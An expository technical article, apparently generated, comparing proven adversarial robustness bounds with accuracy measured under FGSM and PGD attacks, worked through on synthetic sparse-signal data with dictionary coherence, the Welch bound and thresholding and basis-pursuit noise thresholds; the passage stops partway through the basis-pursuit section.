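# Theoretical robustness bounds and measured accuracy under attack on synthetic data

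## What a robustness bound states and what an attack measures

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as the digit in a scanned image. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that someone chooses to make the classifier give the wrong label. For example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by moving each input value by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

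Researchers study this weakness by proving robustness bounds and by running attacks. A robustness bound is a proven statement about how much adversarial noise a given classifier, or any classifier, can tolerate. An attack is an algorithm that searches for harmful perturbations, and researchers count the inputs that the classifier still gets right under it. When the inputs come from a generative model (an explicit probabilistic recipe for drawing inputs and labels), researchers can compute both the bound and the accuracy under attack for the same problem and plot them on the same axes. The two usually differ, and the reasons are easy to misread without careful definitions.

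### Perturbation size, robust accuracy and margin

The input is a vector x of n numbers. The attacker replaces it with x + δ, and the perturbation size ε is the largest norm that δ may have. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by 0.1 at once, whereas an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 allows one pixel to change by 0.1 only if the others don't change. If every entry changes by ε, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is ε and its ℓ2 norm is ε√n, which is 28 times larger for an image of 784 pixels, so a value of ε means very little unless its norm is named.

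Robust accuracy, R(ε), is the share of inputs x that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation δ of size at most ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. It never rises as ε grows, because a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The definition also assumes that x + δ has the same correct label as x, which is reasonable only while ε is small compared with the distance between the classes.

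Most classifiers decide by computing scores. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the classifier computes one score f(x) and predicts the class that matches its sign. The margin, y·f(x), measures how far the score is from zero, where the decision changes. It is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. With more classes, the margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the robustness of an input x as a minimisation problem, finding the smallest margin within distance ε of x and checking whether it is above zero.

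A margin is measured in units of score, not input. Doubling every weight and bias in a linear classifier doubles all its margins without changing any of its decisions. Converting a margin into a tolerated perturbation size requires knowing how fast the score can change as the input changes. This rate is hard to determine for a deep network, but it can be derived in a few lines for a linear score.

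### The linear score

Let f(x) = w·x + b, with a weight vector w and a constant b. After a perturbation the score is f(x) + w·δ, so only the term w·δ matters. The largest value that w·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. With a budget of ε the attacker can therefore shift the score by ε‖w‖\* and no more. The score reaches zero at

ε = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

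and any larger budget changes its sign. For ℓ2 perturbations the dual norm is the ℓ2 norm again (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the most damaging δ points along w or directly against it. For ℓ∞ perturbations each entry can move by ε independently, so the attacker moves every one of them in whichever direction hurts. The dual norm is then the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights.

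With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. In ℓ2, the norm of w is 5, so the label can change once ε exceeds 5/5 = 1. The worst perturbation of size 1 is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves x to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. In ℓ∞, the dual norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. Subtracting 5/7 from both entries of x also brings the score to zero.

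The two thresholds are close because w has only two entries. With 100 entries, each of weight 0.1, the ℓ2 norm of w is 1 and the ℓ1 norm is 10. An input with score 1 then tolerates an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 but an ℓ∞ perturbation of only 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues used this growth of the ℓ1 norm with dimension to explain why changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. It also explains why random noise shifts the score much less than an attack does. If each of the 100 entries moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.1, a tenth of the shift from the aligned perturbation.

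For a linear classifier, the formula gives the whole robust accuracy curve, because R(ε) is the share of inputs whose margin exceeds ε‖w‖\*. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, on real images of handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.25. Its robust accuracy at that size was therefore 1%, and no other attack of the same size could have lowered it further.

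### Guarantees, limits and exact values

A guarantee is a proved lower bound on the noise that a given classifier tolerates, or on its robust accuracy. The classifier may tolerate far more. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) proves guarantees for classifiers of sparse signals, the running example in later sections. The paper describes its result as an "upper bound on the permitted energy of the perturbation". This limits how much noise the attacker may add while the theorem still applies, so it is a lower bound on what the classifier withstands.

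A limit is a proved upper bound on the robustness of every classifier, or of every classifier with a given error rate. It is derived from the data rather than from a particular set of weights. If two classes overlap, so that the same input can have either label, no classifier can always be right, and requiring predictions to stay constant around each input causes more errors near the overlap. If a trained classifier falls well short of a limit, the classifier may be poor, or the limit may be higher than any classifier can reach.

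An exact value is available for the linear score and for some trained networks. For networks, it comes from complete verification, a search that, given enough time, determines whether an adversarial example exists for each input. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports the first such result for a classifier of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, the search found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test samples and proved that none existed for the rest, so robust accuracy was 95.62%. However, the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

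Guarantees also differ in how many inputs one number has to cover. A noise threshold is a single value of ε below which the guarantee holds for every input the model can produce. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which a guarantee, computed input by input, holds at a given ε, so it varies with ε. For example, suppose the classifier with w = (3, 4) is applied to four inputs with margins 1, 2, 5 and 10. Their ℓ2 tolerances are 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 2. The best possible noise threshold is 0.2, the smallest of these tolerances. At ε = 0.5, the classifier still gets half of the inputs right under every allowed perturbation. Romano and colleagues likewise take the smallest margin over all signals, so that their claims hold for every signal. A rare input can therefore determine the threshold while hardly changing the average.

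### Two common attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which applies the linear argument to nonlinear networks. The loss is a number that is large when the network does badly on the correct label, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input entry increases. FGSM moves every entry by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. In ℓ2, the same reasoning gives a step of length ε along the gradient itself.

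The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the worst case exactly for a linear two-class score, but for a network it assumes that the gradient at x remains a good description out to distance ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks whose output is linear within separate regions of the input space. The original input and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions, and the output was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A single step often succeeds, but it is not guaranteed to be the most damaging one.

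Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the allowed region of size ε, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside it. The search is usually repeated from several random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks which use only gradients would do little better. This is decent evidence, but it comes from the same kind of search whose completeness is in doubt, and they acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. That figure is an upper bound on the network's robust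 accuracy, and there is no proof that the true value is close to it.

### The order of the curves and the two parts of the gap

Accuracy under attack, A(ε), is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after one particular attack. Write C(ε) for certified accuracy. An input with a valid guarantee is robust, and a robust input survives every attack, so on the same inputs

C(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ A(ε).

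Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) state this ordering with strict inequalities in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, but equality is possible and is the most informative outcome because it determines R(ε) exactly. Any valid limit is also an upper bound on R(ε), but not necessarily on A(ε). If a classifier's accuracy under attack exceeds a valid limit, the attack must have failed to find some successful perturbations.

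What a plot usually shows is C and A without R. The visible gap between them is a sum:

A(ε) − C(ε) = [A(ε) − R(ε)] + [R(ε) − C(ε)].

The first bracket is the weakness of the attack and the second is the looseness of the bound. Perturbation sizes for a single input can be split the same way. In the earlier example, x = (2, 1), the true ℓ2 threshold is 1. If an analyst replaces the ℓ2 norm of w with the ℓ1 norm, which is never smaller, the guarantee is valid but allows only 5/7, about 0.71. Its slack, the ratio of the smallest perturbation that changes the label to the size the guarantee allows, is 1.4. An attacker who alters only the first entry, whose weight is 3, needs a change of 5/3, about 1.67. This is 2.33 times the size the guarantee allows. That ratio is the product of 1.4 from the bound and 1.67 from the attack, but the two factors cannot be separated without knowing the true threshold.

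Measurements on trained networks show how misleading a gap can be. Maleki and colleagues examined two MNIST networks with the same architecture but different training, under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1. They used a loose, fast verifier based on linear programming and a tighter, much slower one based on semidefinite programming. Both verifiers are incomplete, meaning they can prove that an input is robust, but when they find no proof, the input may or may not be robust.

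| Network | Certified, loose verifier | Certified, tight verifier | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| LP-NN | 82% | 88% | 88% |

With the loose verifier alone, the robust accuracy of Grad-NN could have been anywhere from 42% to 90%. The tight verifier raises the lower bound to 88%, so at least 46 of those 48 points came from the looseness of the first bound, and the other two remain unexplained. For LP-NN, whose training favoured the loose verifier, the tight certificate and the attack give the same figure, so its robust accuracy on those inputs is 88%. Grad-NN is therefore at least as robust as LP-NN, although the loose certificates would have ranked LP-NN far ahead. The tight verifier took about 329 minutes per input on average.

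A gap between a robustness bound and accuracy under attack can arise because the attack misses adversarial examples, as well as because the bound is loose. Across the networks in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the exact search certified more samples than the best earlier verifier and found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack. The true robust accuracy therefore lay strictly between the earlier verifier's bound and the accuracy measured under that attack.

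Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are comparable only if they use the same norm and the same inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares ℓ2 certificates with an ℓ∞ attack of the same numerical size. The ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations that the ℓ2 certificate does not cover, so an attack result below the certified accuracy would not have contradicted the theory. The attack figure also excludes inputs that the classifier already got wrong, while the certified figure includes them. The paper rightly calls the comparison a consistency check, but then takes a gap of up to 30 percentage points as evidence that its statistical bound is conservative. That conclusion seems premature, because the perturbations were transferred from a substitute model and the attack may have been weak.

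### Why the source of the data matters

On real images, a wide gap can also mean that the guarantee does not apply. A theorem may require the smallest margin over every possible input, which nobody can compute for photographs. One can only use the smallest margin in the test set, which may be larger. Limits on accuracy have a similar problem, because they depend on how the classes are distributed. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculated a limit of 85.72% for Moons, a synthetic problem with two crescent-shaped classes whose densities follow known equations, at an ℓ∞ size of 0.15. A network reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%, so there was little room for improvement. For the photographs of CIFAR-10, they had to estimate the densities from the images. Their limit was 67.49%, against 62.84% for the best published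 method, and some of that gap may be error in the estimate.

When the generative model is known, the premises of a theorem either hold by construction or can be checked. The experimenter can compute the constants in the bound and draw as many fresh inputs as the measurement needs. If the guarantee then exceeds the attack curve by more than sampling error, there is a mistake in the proof, the code or the choice of norm. Otherwise, the gap between them comes from the looseness of the bound and the weakness of the attack. Separating the two requires the exact value of R(ε), which can be computed from a known model only when the classifier is simple enough. Romano and colleagues knew every constant in the bounds for their synthetic signals, but their classifiers are not linear in the input and they tested them only with FGSM, so one cannot tell from their plot alone how much of the gap comes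 from each source.

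## Drawing test data from a known model

Comparing a bound with an attack on synthetic data requires a method for drawing and labelling inputs. *SynBench* (2022) draws each class from a Gaussian distribution, for which a formula gives the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and other studies place two classes on concentric spheres. The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so *GREAT Score* (2023) uses a trained image generator as a stand-in. Romano and colleagues chose a model that has more structure than a Gaussian but less than an image generator, and in which every quantity is still known.

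### The sparse-signal recipe

Each signal in this model is a combination of a few columns of a fixed matrix D, called the dictionary. The columns are called atoms, and each has length 1. A signal is x = DΓ, where Γ, the sparse representation of x, is a vector of coefficients, most of them zero. The signals have 100 entries. One experiment uses a dictionary of 40 atoms and the other uses one of 150. In both, four coefficients are nonzero and have absolute values between 1 and 2.

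The label comes from a random unit vector w, with one weight per atom. A signal belongs to class 1 if w·Γ is positive and to class −1 if it is negative. Romano and colleagues then discard every signal for which |w·Γ| is below 1. Suppose the four coefficients are 1.5, −1.2, 1.8 and 1.1, and the weights of their atoms are 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.25. Then w·Γ is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.275 = 1.145, so they keep the signal with label 1. If the second weight were 0.2 instead of −0.2, w·Γ would be 0.665 and they would discard the signal.

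The number and size of the coefficients determine how large ε is relative to the signal. When the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of x is close to the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum averages 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3, if the magnitudes are uniform between 1 and 2 (the paper gives only the range). A typical signal then has a length of about 3, so an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.3 is about a tenth of that. The ratio between the smallest and largest magnitudes also matters, because a classifier must distinguish a real coefficient of 1 from the interference that coefficients of 2 cause on other atoms.

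That interference depends on the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. If a signal contains one atom with coefficient 2, that atom alone can contribute as much as 2μ to the signal's inner product with an absent atom.

With 40 independent atoms, ordinary least squares recovers Γ from a clean signal. With 150 atoms, infinitely many coefficient vectors produce the same signal, and Γ can be identified only because it is sparse. The label is still well defined for randomly drawn atoms, because two different four-atom combinations could give the same signal only if some eight atoms were linearly dependent, which has probability zero in 100 dimensions. But the right combination is hard to find, especially after an attacker has changed x.

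Because w has length 1, |w·Γ| is the distance from Γ to the decision boundary in the space of coefficients. The score has no constant term, which keeps the two classes about equally common.

### How much the margin costs

The guarantees require a margin that holds for every signal, so the experiment discards signals too close to the boundary. Without this step, some signals would lie arbitrarily close to it, and no positive noise threshold could cover them all.

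Romano and colleagues do not report how many draws survive, so the estimates below are calculated from their recipe. Each entry of a random unit vector w with m entries has mean zero and variance 1/m, so the score w·Γ has variance 9.33/m. If the score were Gaussian, the survival rates would be as follows.

| | 40 atoms | 150 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Cut-off of 1, in standard deviations | 2.07 | 4.01 |
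| Share of draws that survive | 3.8% | 0.006% |
| Draws needed to keep 10,000 signals | 260,000 | 160 million |
| Average absolute score of the survivors | 1.18 | 1.06 |

The Gaussian approximation is least reliable far out in the tail. Allowing the sum of squared coefficients to vary, instead of fixing it at its average, raises the rate for 150 atoms to about 9 in 100,000, though the rate depends on w. Even at this low rate, little computation is needed, because each test takes only four multiplications and can be done before the signal is built.

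The larger problem is that the surviving signals are unusual. No coefficient exceeds 2, so a signal can reach a score of 1 only if the absolute weights of its four atoms add up to at least 0.5. Four typical weights total about 0.5 when there are 40 atoms, but only about 0.26 when there are 150. In the larger dictionary, the surviving signals are therefore made mostly of atoms with exceptionally large weights. Their coefficients also tend to be near 2, with signs that match those of the weights. The accuracy curve describes these signals, not the sparse model as a whole.

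Selection also makes the bound look better in one respect. A guarantee based on the smallest margin is loose when most signals have much larger margins. In this experiment, the average margin of the selected signals is only 6% to 18% above the cut-off, so using the smallest margin instead of each signal's own can account for little of the bound's slack.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) scaled every signal to length 1 and discarded those with a margin below 0.05. This cut-off is milder than the one in the earlier experiment, at about a sixth of the margin relative to signal length. Roughly 60% of draws would survive if the estimated coefficient vectors also had length 1, and fewer if the vectors were shorter. For classes that are not separable, Sulam and colleagues describe choosing a margin that a fixed share of a validation set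 attains, such as 75%, and guaranteeing only that share. This avoids conditioning the whole test on rare signals.

### Making a dictionary with low coherence

Drawing random atoms and scaling them to length 1 does not give low coherence. The inner product of two random directions in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the coherence μ is the largest value over all pairs. There are 780 pairs among 40 atoms and 11,175 among 150, so the typical coherence is about 0.33 in the smaller dictionary and 0.39 in the larger. The guarantees for four nonzero coefficients require a coherence below about 0.09, which no practical number of redraws would produce.

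Romano and colleagues describe their dictionary as random with low mutual coherence, but they don't report its coherence or how they generated it. If the guarantees apply, Romano and colleagues must have done more than draw a random dictionary and normalise it.

This is easy with 40 atoms in 100 dimensions. One can start from 40 perpendicular unit vectors, for which the coherence μ is zero, then add random noise to each and rescale it to unit length. Noise a tenth as long as an atom gives a coherence of about 0.05, and the coherence varies smoothly with the amount of noise.

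With more atoms than dimensions, coherence cannot reach zero. Let n be the dimension and m the number of atoms. The Gram matrix G = DᵀD contains all the inner products between atoms, with ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most n of them are nonzero, which means that their squares add up to at least m²/n. The same sum of squares equals the sum of the squared entries of G, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Rearranging gives the Welch bound:

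μ ≥ √[(m − n) / (n(m − 1))].

The Welch bound on coherence is 0.058 for 150 atoms in 100 dimensions. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) shows that a dictionary attains the bound only if every pair of atoms has the same absolute inner product, and that the bound approaches 1/√n when atoms far outnumber the n dimensions. In 100 dimensions that limit is 0.1, which is too high for the guarantees to hold with four coefficients. *Optimized Projections for Compressed Sensing via Direct Mutual Coherence Minimization* (2015) adds that no dictionary attains the bound once the number of atoms is large, so the lowest coherence achievable in practice can be higher.

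Algorithms approach the minimum by editing the Gram matrix. A common scheme works as follows:

1. Compute G and shrink every off-diagonal entry that exceeds a target value.
2. Keep only the n largest eigenvalues, because the edited matrix usually no longer corresponds to any dictionary in n dimensions.
3. Factor the result to recover a dictionary, rescale its atoms to length 1 and repeat.

*Optimized Compressed Sensing via Incoherent Frames Designed by Convex Optimization* (2015) reports that such alternating projections work well, especially for small dictionaries, but need many iterations. It also describes a method that solves a series of convex problems, each lowering the coherence of the previous dictionary. *Algorithms for the Construction of Incoherent Frames Under Various Design Constraints* (2018) extends the convex approach to dictionaries whose entries must also be nonnegative,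 mostly zero or equal in magnitude.

Sulam and colleagues used a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.054. The Welch minimum for that size is 0.041 and a random draw would typically give 0.38, so their dictionary was close to the best possible. There is no reason to expect such low coherence in a dictionary that a network learns from images. When they trained one on MNIST, they added a penalty that pushed the inner products between atoms towards zero.

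### True parameters or learned ones

In a synthetic experiment, a classifier can use the true D and w or learn them from examples. Romano and colleagues use the true ones. Their thresholding classifier multiplies x by Dᵀ, sets small entries to zero, shrinks the others and applies w. Their basis-pursuit classifier estimates Γ by solving a least-squares problem with an ℓ1 penalty, then applies the same w. Neither classifier learns anything, so learning error doesn't contribute to the gap between the bound and the accuracy measured under attack. A perturbed signal can be misclassified only because of error in the estimate of Γ, and whether that error changes the label depends on the margin.

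Drawing test data from a known model makes the gap between the theoretical bound and measured accuracy easier to interpret, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. On photographs, Romano and colleagues had to let each classifier learn its own dictionary, so differences in robustness there reflect both the method for estimating Γ and the training.

The source of the labels also affects what the test measures. Romano and colleagues take the labels from the true Γ, so a classifier can make mistakes even at ε = 0 if it estimates Γ badly. Sulam and colleagues take them from their own estimator's output on the clean signal. Clean accuracy is then 100% by construction, and the attack measures only whether the prediction changes, so the test cannot reveal whether a stable estimator is wrong.

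Sulam and colleagues also bound the difference between the average robust loss on N training signals and the average over the whole distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, the difference is at most of order √[(n + 1)m/N], leaving out logarithmic factors. With m = 120 atoms in n = 100 dimensions, bringing that expression down to 0.1 takes about 1.2 million signals, and the logarithmic factors raise the number further. Training may need far fewer signals, since the theorem has to cover every dictionary that satisfies its conditions.

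The experimenter can learn more by directly comparing three versions of the same classifier on the same signals: one with the true dictionary D and weights w, one with the true D and a learned w, and one that learns both. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second comes from learning the weights, and the further drop to the third comes from learning the dictionary. Repeating the comparison with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training signals shows whether more data would remove the loss.

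### Changing one factor at a time

Romano and colleagues found a small gap between the two classifiers with 40 atoms and a larger one with 150, and they attributed the change to coherence. That explanation is plausible, but the number of atoms also changed, which made the selection more severe and left the second test set with much rarer signals than the first. Comparing the two experiments therefore cannot establish which of these differences widened the gap.

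Coherence is the easiest factor to isolate, because whether a coefficient vector is kept depends on w and Γ but not on D. The experimenter can draw 150 weights and a set of coefficient vectors once, then build signals from those vectors using several dictionaries of different coherence. If the gap widens as coherence rises, the selection of coefficient vectors cannot be the reason.

The number of nonzero coefficients needs more care, because raising it increases the variance of the score. With 40 atoms and a cut-off of 1, the Gaussian estimate of the survival rate is 0.3% for two nonzero coefficients, 4% for four and 14% for eight. One can fix either the cut-off or the survival rate, but not both, so it is sensible to run the comparison each way. To study the margin, one can apply several cut-offs to a single pool of draws. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep about 30% of draws with 40 atoms. Raising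 the dimension lowers the coherence of random atoms and, if the number of atoms also grows, shrinks the individual weights. A fair comparison therefore needs dictionaries tuned to the same μ. Training-set size affects only the classifiers that learn, and the version with the true parameters serves as the reference.

This design can miss interactions. The guarantee for the thresholding classifier multiplies coherence by a factor that grows with the number of nonzero coefficients, so the same rise in coherence lowers the guarantee more for signals with eight nonzero coefficients than for signals with four. An experiment that uses only four can therefore understate the effect at eight. When theory predicts a product like this, the experimenter should vary both factors together on a small grid.

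### How many signals and how many dictionaries

Each point on an accuracy curve is a proportion with binomial sampling error. If a classifier labels a fraction a of N signals correctly, the standard error is √[a(1 − a)/N]. For 1,000 signals and a = 0.9, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 88% to 92%. With 10,000 signals, the interval extends about 0.6 points either side of 90%.

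The formula is unreliable near 100%, and at exactly 100% it gives an interval of zero width. If the true error rate is q, the probability of seeing no errors in N signals is (1 − q)^N, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N. After 1,000 signals without an error, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. For other shares near 0% or 100%, a Wilson or exact binomial interval is better.

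A noise threshold implies the stronger claim that no signal in the model fails when the noise is below it. Sampling cannot confirm this, but a single failure below the threshold shows that either the claim or the code is wrong. In the experiment with 150 atoms, the 3/N rule applies only to signals that pass the selection, and most signals from the original model do not pass.

Experiments normally use the same signals for every value of ε, so the points on a curve tend to be too high or too low together. A claim about the whole curve needs wider intervals than a claim about one point. For 20 values of ε, using 3.02 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96 is a safe correction.

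Testing two classifiers on the same signals makes it easier to detect a difference in their accuracy. Suppose each is right on about 90% of 1,000 signals, with 30 signals misclassified only by the thresholding classifier and 10 only by the basis-pursuit classifier. Their accuracies differ by 2 percentage points. On separate test sets, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.3 points, so it could easily be chance. On shared signals, only the 40 disagreements contribute to the difference, so the standard error falls to about 0.6 points and the difference is unlikely to be chance.

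Test signals should come from several random dictionaries, because drawing more signals from one dictionary does not reduce the error due to the choice of dictionary. Suppose accuracy varies between random dictionaries with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then 10,000 signals from one dictionary estimate the average over dictionaries with a standard error of about 3 points, almost all of it due to the choice of dictionary. Spreading the same 10,000 signals over 20 dictionaries reduces the error to about 0.7 points. The weight vector should change as well, because with 150 atoms the surviving signals depend heavily on its few largest entries. Romano and colleagues report neither the number of signals nor any repetition over dictionaries, so readers cannot put intervals around their curves.

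### A reproducible recipe

1. Fix and record the random seed, the dimension (100), the number of atoms (40 or 150), the number of nonzero coefficients (4), the range and distribution of their magnitudes (uniform from 1 to 2), their signs (random) and the cut-off (1).
2. Build a dictionary with atoms of length 1. For 40 atoms, perturb a set of perpendicular vectors. For 150, draw random atoms and lower their coherence with an alternating-projection algorithm. Record μ.
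3. Draw the entries of w from a standard Gaussian and divide w by its length.
4. Choose four atoms at random, draw their coefficients and keep the vector Γ if |w·Γ| is at least 1. Continue until 500 vectors remain, and record how many draws this took.
5. Set x = DΓ and label it with the sign of w·Γ. Plot the distribution of the surviving scores and count how often each atom occurs, so that readers can see what the selection did.
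6. Give the classifiers the true D and w and measure their accuracy at ε = 0. Then train the versions that learn w, or both D and w, on separate signals from the same model.
7. Attack the same 500 signals for every classifier and every ε. Save the outcome for each signal, since averages alone do not allow paired comparisons.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with at least 20 new pairs of D and w. Compute the standard error from the variation between pairs, not from the pooled signals.
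9. Change one factor, reuse as many of the earlier draws as the change allows and run the comparison again.

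## Computing noise thresholds for sparse signals

Romano and colleagues prove a noise threshold in the ℓ2 norm for each of their two classifiers, the thresholding classifier (Corollary 1) and the basis-pursuit classifier (Corollary 2). Both proofs bound the error in the estimated coefficients, use that bound to limit the error in the score, and require the score error to stay below the margin. The paper plots the thresholds without printing their values, so the numbers below, and the comparisons based on them, are new calculations from the formulas. They use the experiment's settings: four nonzero coefficients with magnitudes between 1 and 2, a margin of 1, and a weight vector w of length 1.

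### From coefficient error to label

Let Γ̂ be the estimate of Γ that a classifier computes from the perturbed signal x + δ. Its score is

w·Γ̂ = w·Γ + w·(Γ̂ − Γ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most ‖w‖₂‖Γ̂ − Γ‖₂ in absolute value. The true score w·Γ is at least as far from zero as the margin M, so the label cannot change if

‖Γ̂ − Γ‖₂ < M / ‖w‖₂.

In the experiment the right-hand side is 1, so any estimate within ℓ2 distance 1 of the true Γ gives the correct label. Romano and colleagues point out that the estimate does not have to use the right atoms. A spurious coefficient of 0.1 on an absent atom shifts the score by at most 0.1.

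The simplest case is a classifier that searches all combinations of atoms for the sparsest vector that reproduces the perturbed signal to within ε. The true Γ meets that requirement, so the search never returns more than k nonzero coefficients, where k is the number in Γ. The signals DΓ̂ and DΓ both lie within ε of x + δ and therefore within 2ε of each other. Their difference comes from a coefficient vector v = Γ̂ − Γ with at most 2k nonzeros, and for such vectors low coherence prevents D from shrinking lengths much:

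‖Dv‖₂² ≥ (1 − (2k − 1)μ)‖v‖₂².

The error in Γ̂ is therefore at most 2ε/√(1 − (2k − 1)μ). With four nonzeros, the label is safe as long as ε is below ½√(1 − 7μ), which is 0.5 for perpendicular atoms and 0.39 at a coherence of 0.058. The search requires a lot of computation, because there are about 91,000 ways to choose four atoms from 40 and about 20 million from 150, and the number grows rapidly with k. The two classifiers in the experiment avoid the search, but they have smaller thresholds.

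### The thresholding classifier

The thresholding classifier takes the inner product of the perturbed signal with every atom. For atom dᵢ the result is

dᵢ·(x + δ) = Γᵢ + Σⱼ Γⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) + dᵢ·δ,

where the sum runs over the other atoms in the signal. Γᵢ is the correct coefficient, the sum is interference and the last term is the effect of the attack. The classifier then applies soft thresholding with a threshold β:

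S_β(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − β, 0).

With β = 0.2, soft thresholding turns 1.5 into 1.3, −0.7 into −0.5 and 0.1 into 0. It removes the small values that interference and noise produce on absent atoms, but it also shrinks every coefficient it keeps.

Each atom has length 1, so the attack changes an inner product by at most ε. Each interfering atom adds at most 2μ, because no coefficient exceeds 2. An atom that is present in the signal has three others interfering with it, so its inner product is within 6μ + ε of the true coefficient. An absent atom has four, and its inner product is at most 8μ + ε. To remove every absent atom and keep every present one, β has to satisfy

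8μ + ε < β < 1 − 6μ − ε.

The upper limit contains 1 because that is the smallest magnitude a coefficient can have. When β lies in this range, the absent atoms contribute no error, and each of the four present atoms has an error of at most ε + 6μ + β. The ℓ2 norm of four such errors is at most √4 = 2 times as large. Requiring it to be below 1 gives

ε < 0.5 − 6μ − β.

Corollary 1 gives the same condition for any number of nonzeros k, largest magnitude Γmax, margin and weight vector:

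ε < M / (√k ‖w‖₂) − (k − 1)μΓmax − β.

This is not yet a usable threshold, because the permitted β itself depends on ε. Since β must exceed 8μ + ε, the condition can hold only if 2ε < 0.5 − 14μ, or

ε < 0.25 − 7μ.

For example, suppose μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The classifier selects the right atoms for any β between 0.18 and 0.84, but the label is guaranteed to be correct only for β between 0.18 and 0.34. At β = 0.2, each coefficient is off by at most 0.36 and the score by at most 0.72, which is less than the margin. At β = 0.5, the classifier still selects exactly the right atoms, but the bound on the score error is 1.32, so the proof no longer rules out a wrong label.

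With perpendicular atoms, the threshold is 0.25, about 8% of the length of a typical signal. It reaches zero at μ = 1/28 (about 0.036).

### Why the threshold vanishes with 150 atoms

Romano and colleagues report that the thresholding bound "collapses to zero" in the experiment with 150 atoms, because the coherence is too high. No dictionary of this size could have prevented this, since the guarantee requires a coherence below 0.036 and the Welch bound, the lowest coherence possible for 150 atoms in 100 dimensions, is 0.058. By the same bound, a dictionary in 100 dimensions can have a coherence below 0.036 only if it has at most 114 atoms. The paper does not compare the required coherence with the Welch bound, but the comparison needs only Corollary 1 and the size of the dictionary.

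At the Welch minimum, the corollary would still guarantee that thresholding finds the right four atoms if ε is below about 0.09, but the errors in their coefficients could be too large. β has to be at least 0.46 to exclude absent atoms, and interference can add another 0.35 to the error in each coefficient. The bound on the score error is then about 1.6 even without an attack, well above the margin of 1.

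Changing the experiment could restore a positive threshold. For k nonzeros and magnitudes up to 2, the best threshold is 1/(2√k) − (2k − 1)μ. With two nonzeros and a dictionary at the Welch minimum, this is about 0.18. With three, the guarantee narrowly fails because it requires a coherence below 0.0577 and the Welch minimum is 0.0579. With four nonzeros, all of magnitude 1, interference is half as strong and the threshold would be about 0.05. Raising the margin above 1.62 would also work, but even a margin of 1 excludes nearly all signals drawn with 150 atoms.

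### The basis-pursuit classifier

The basis-pursuit classifier chooses all coefficients together, so it can take account of the overlap between atoms. Its estimate Γ̂ is the vector z that minimises

½‖x + δ − Dz‖₂² + ξ‖z‖₁.

The first term measures how badly Dz reproduces the signal. The second is a penalty ξ multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it favours vectors with many zeros. Romano and colleagues solve the problem iteratively. Each iteration computes the part of the signal that the current estimate leaves unexplained, uses its inner products with the atoms to correct the estimate, and applies a soft threshold. With no iterations after the initial estimate, the procedure reduces to the thresholding classifier.

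Corollary 2 sets the penalty to 4ε and requires

k ≤ ⅓(1 + 1/μ).

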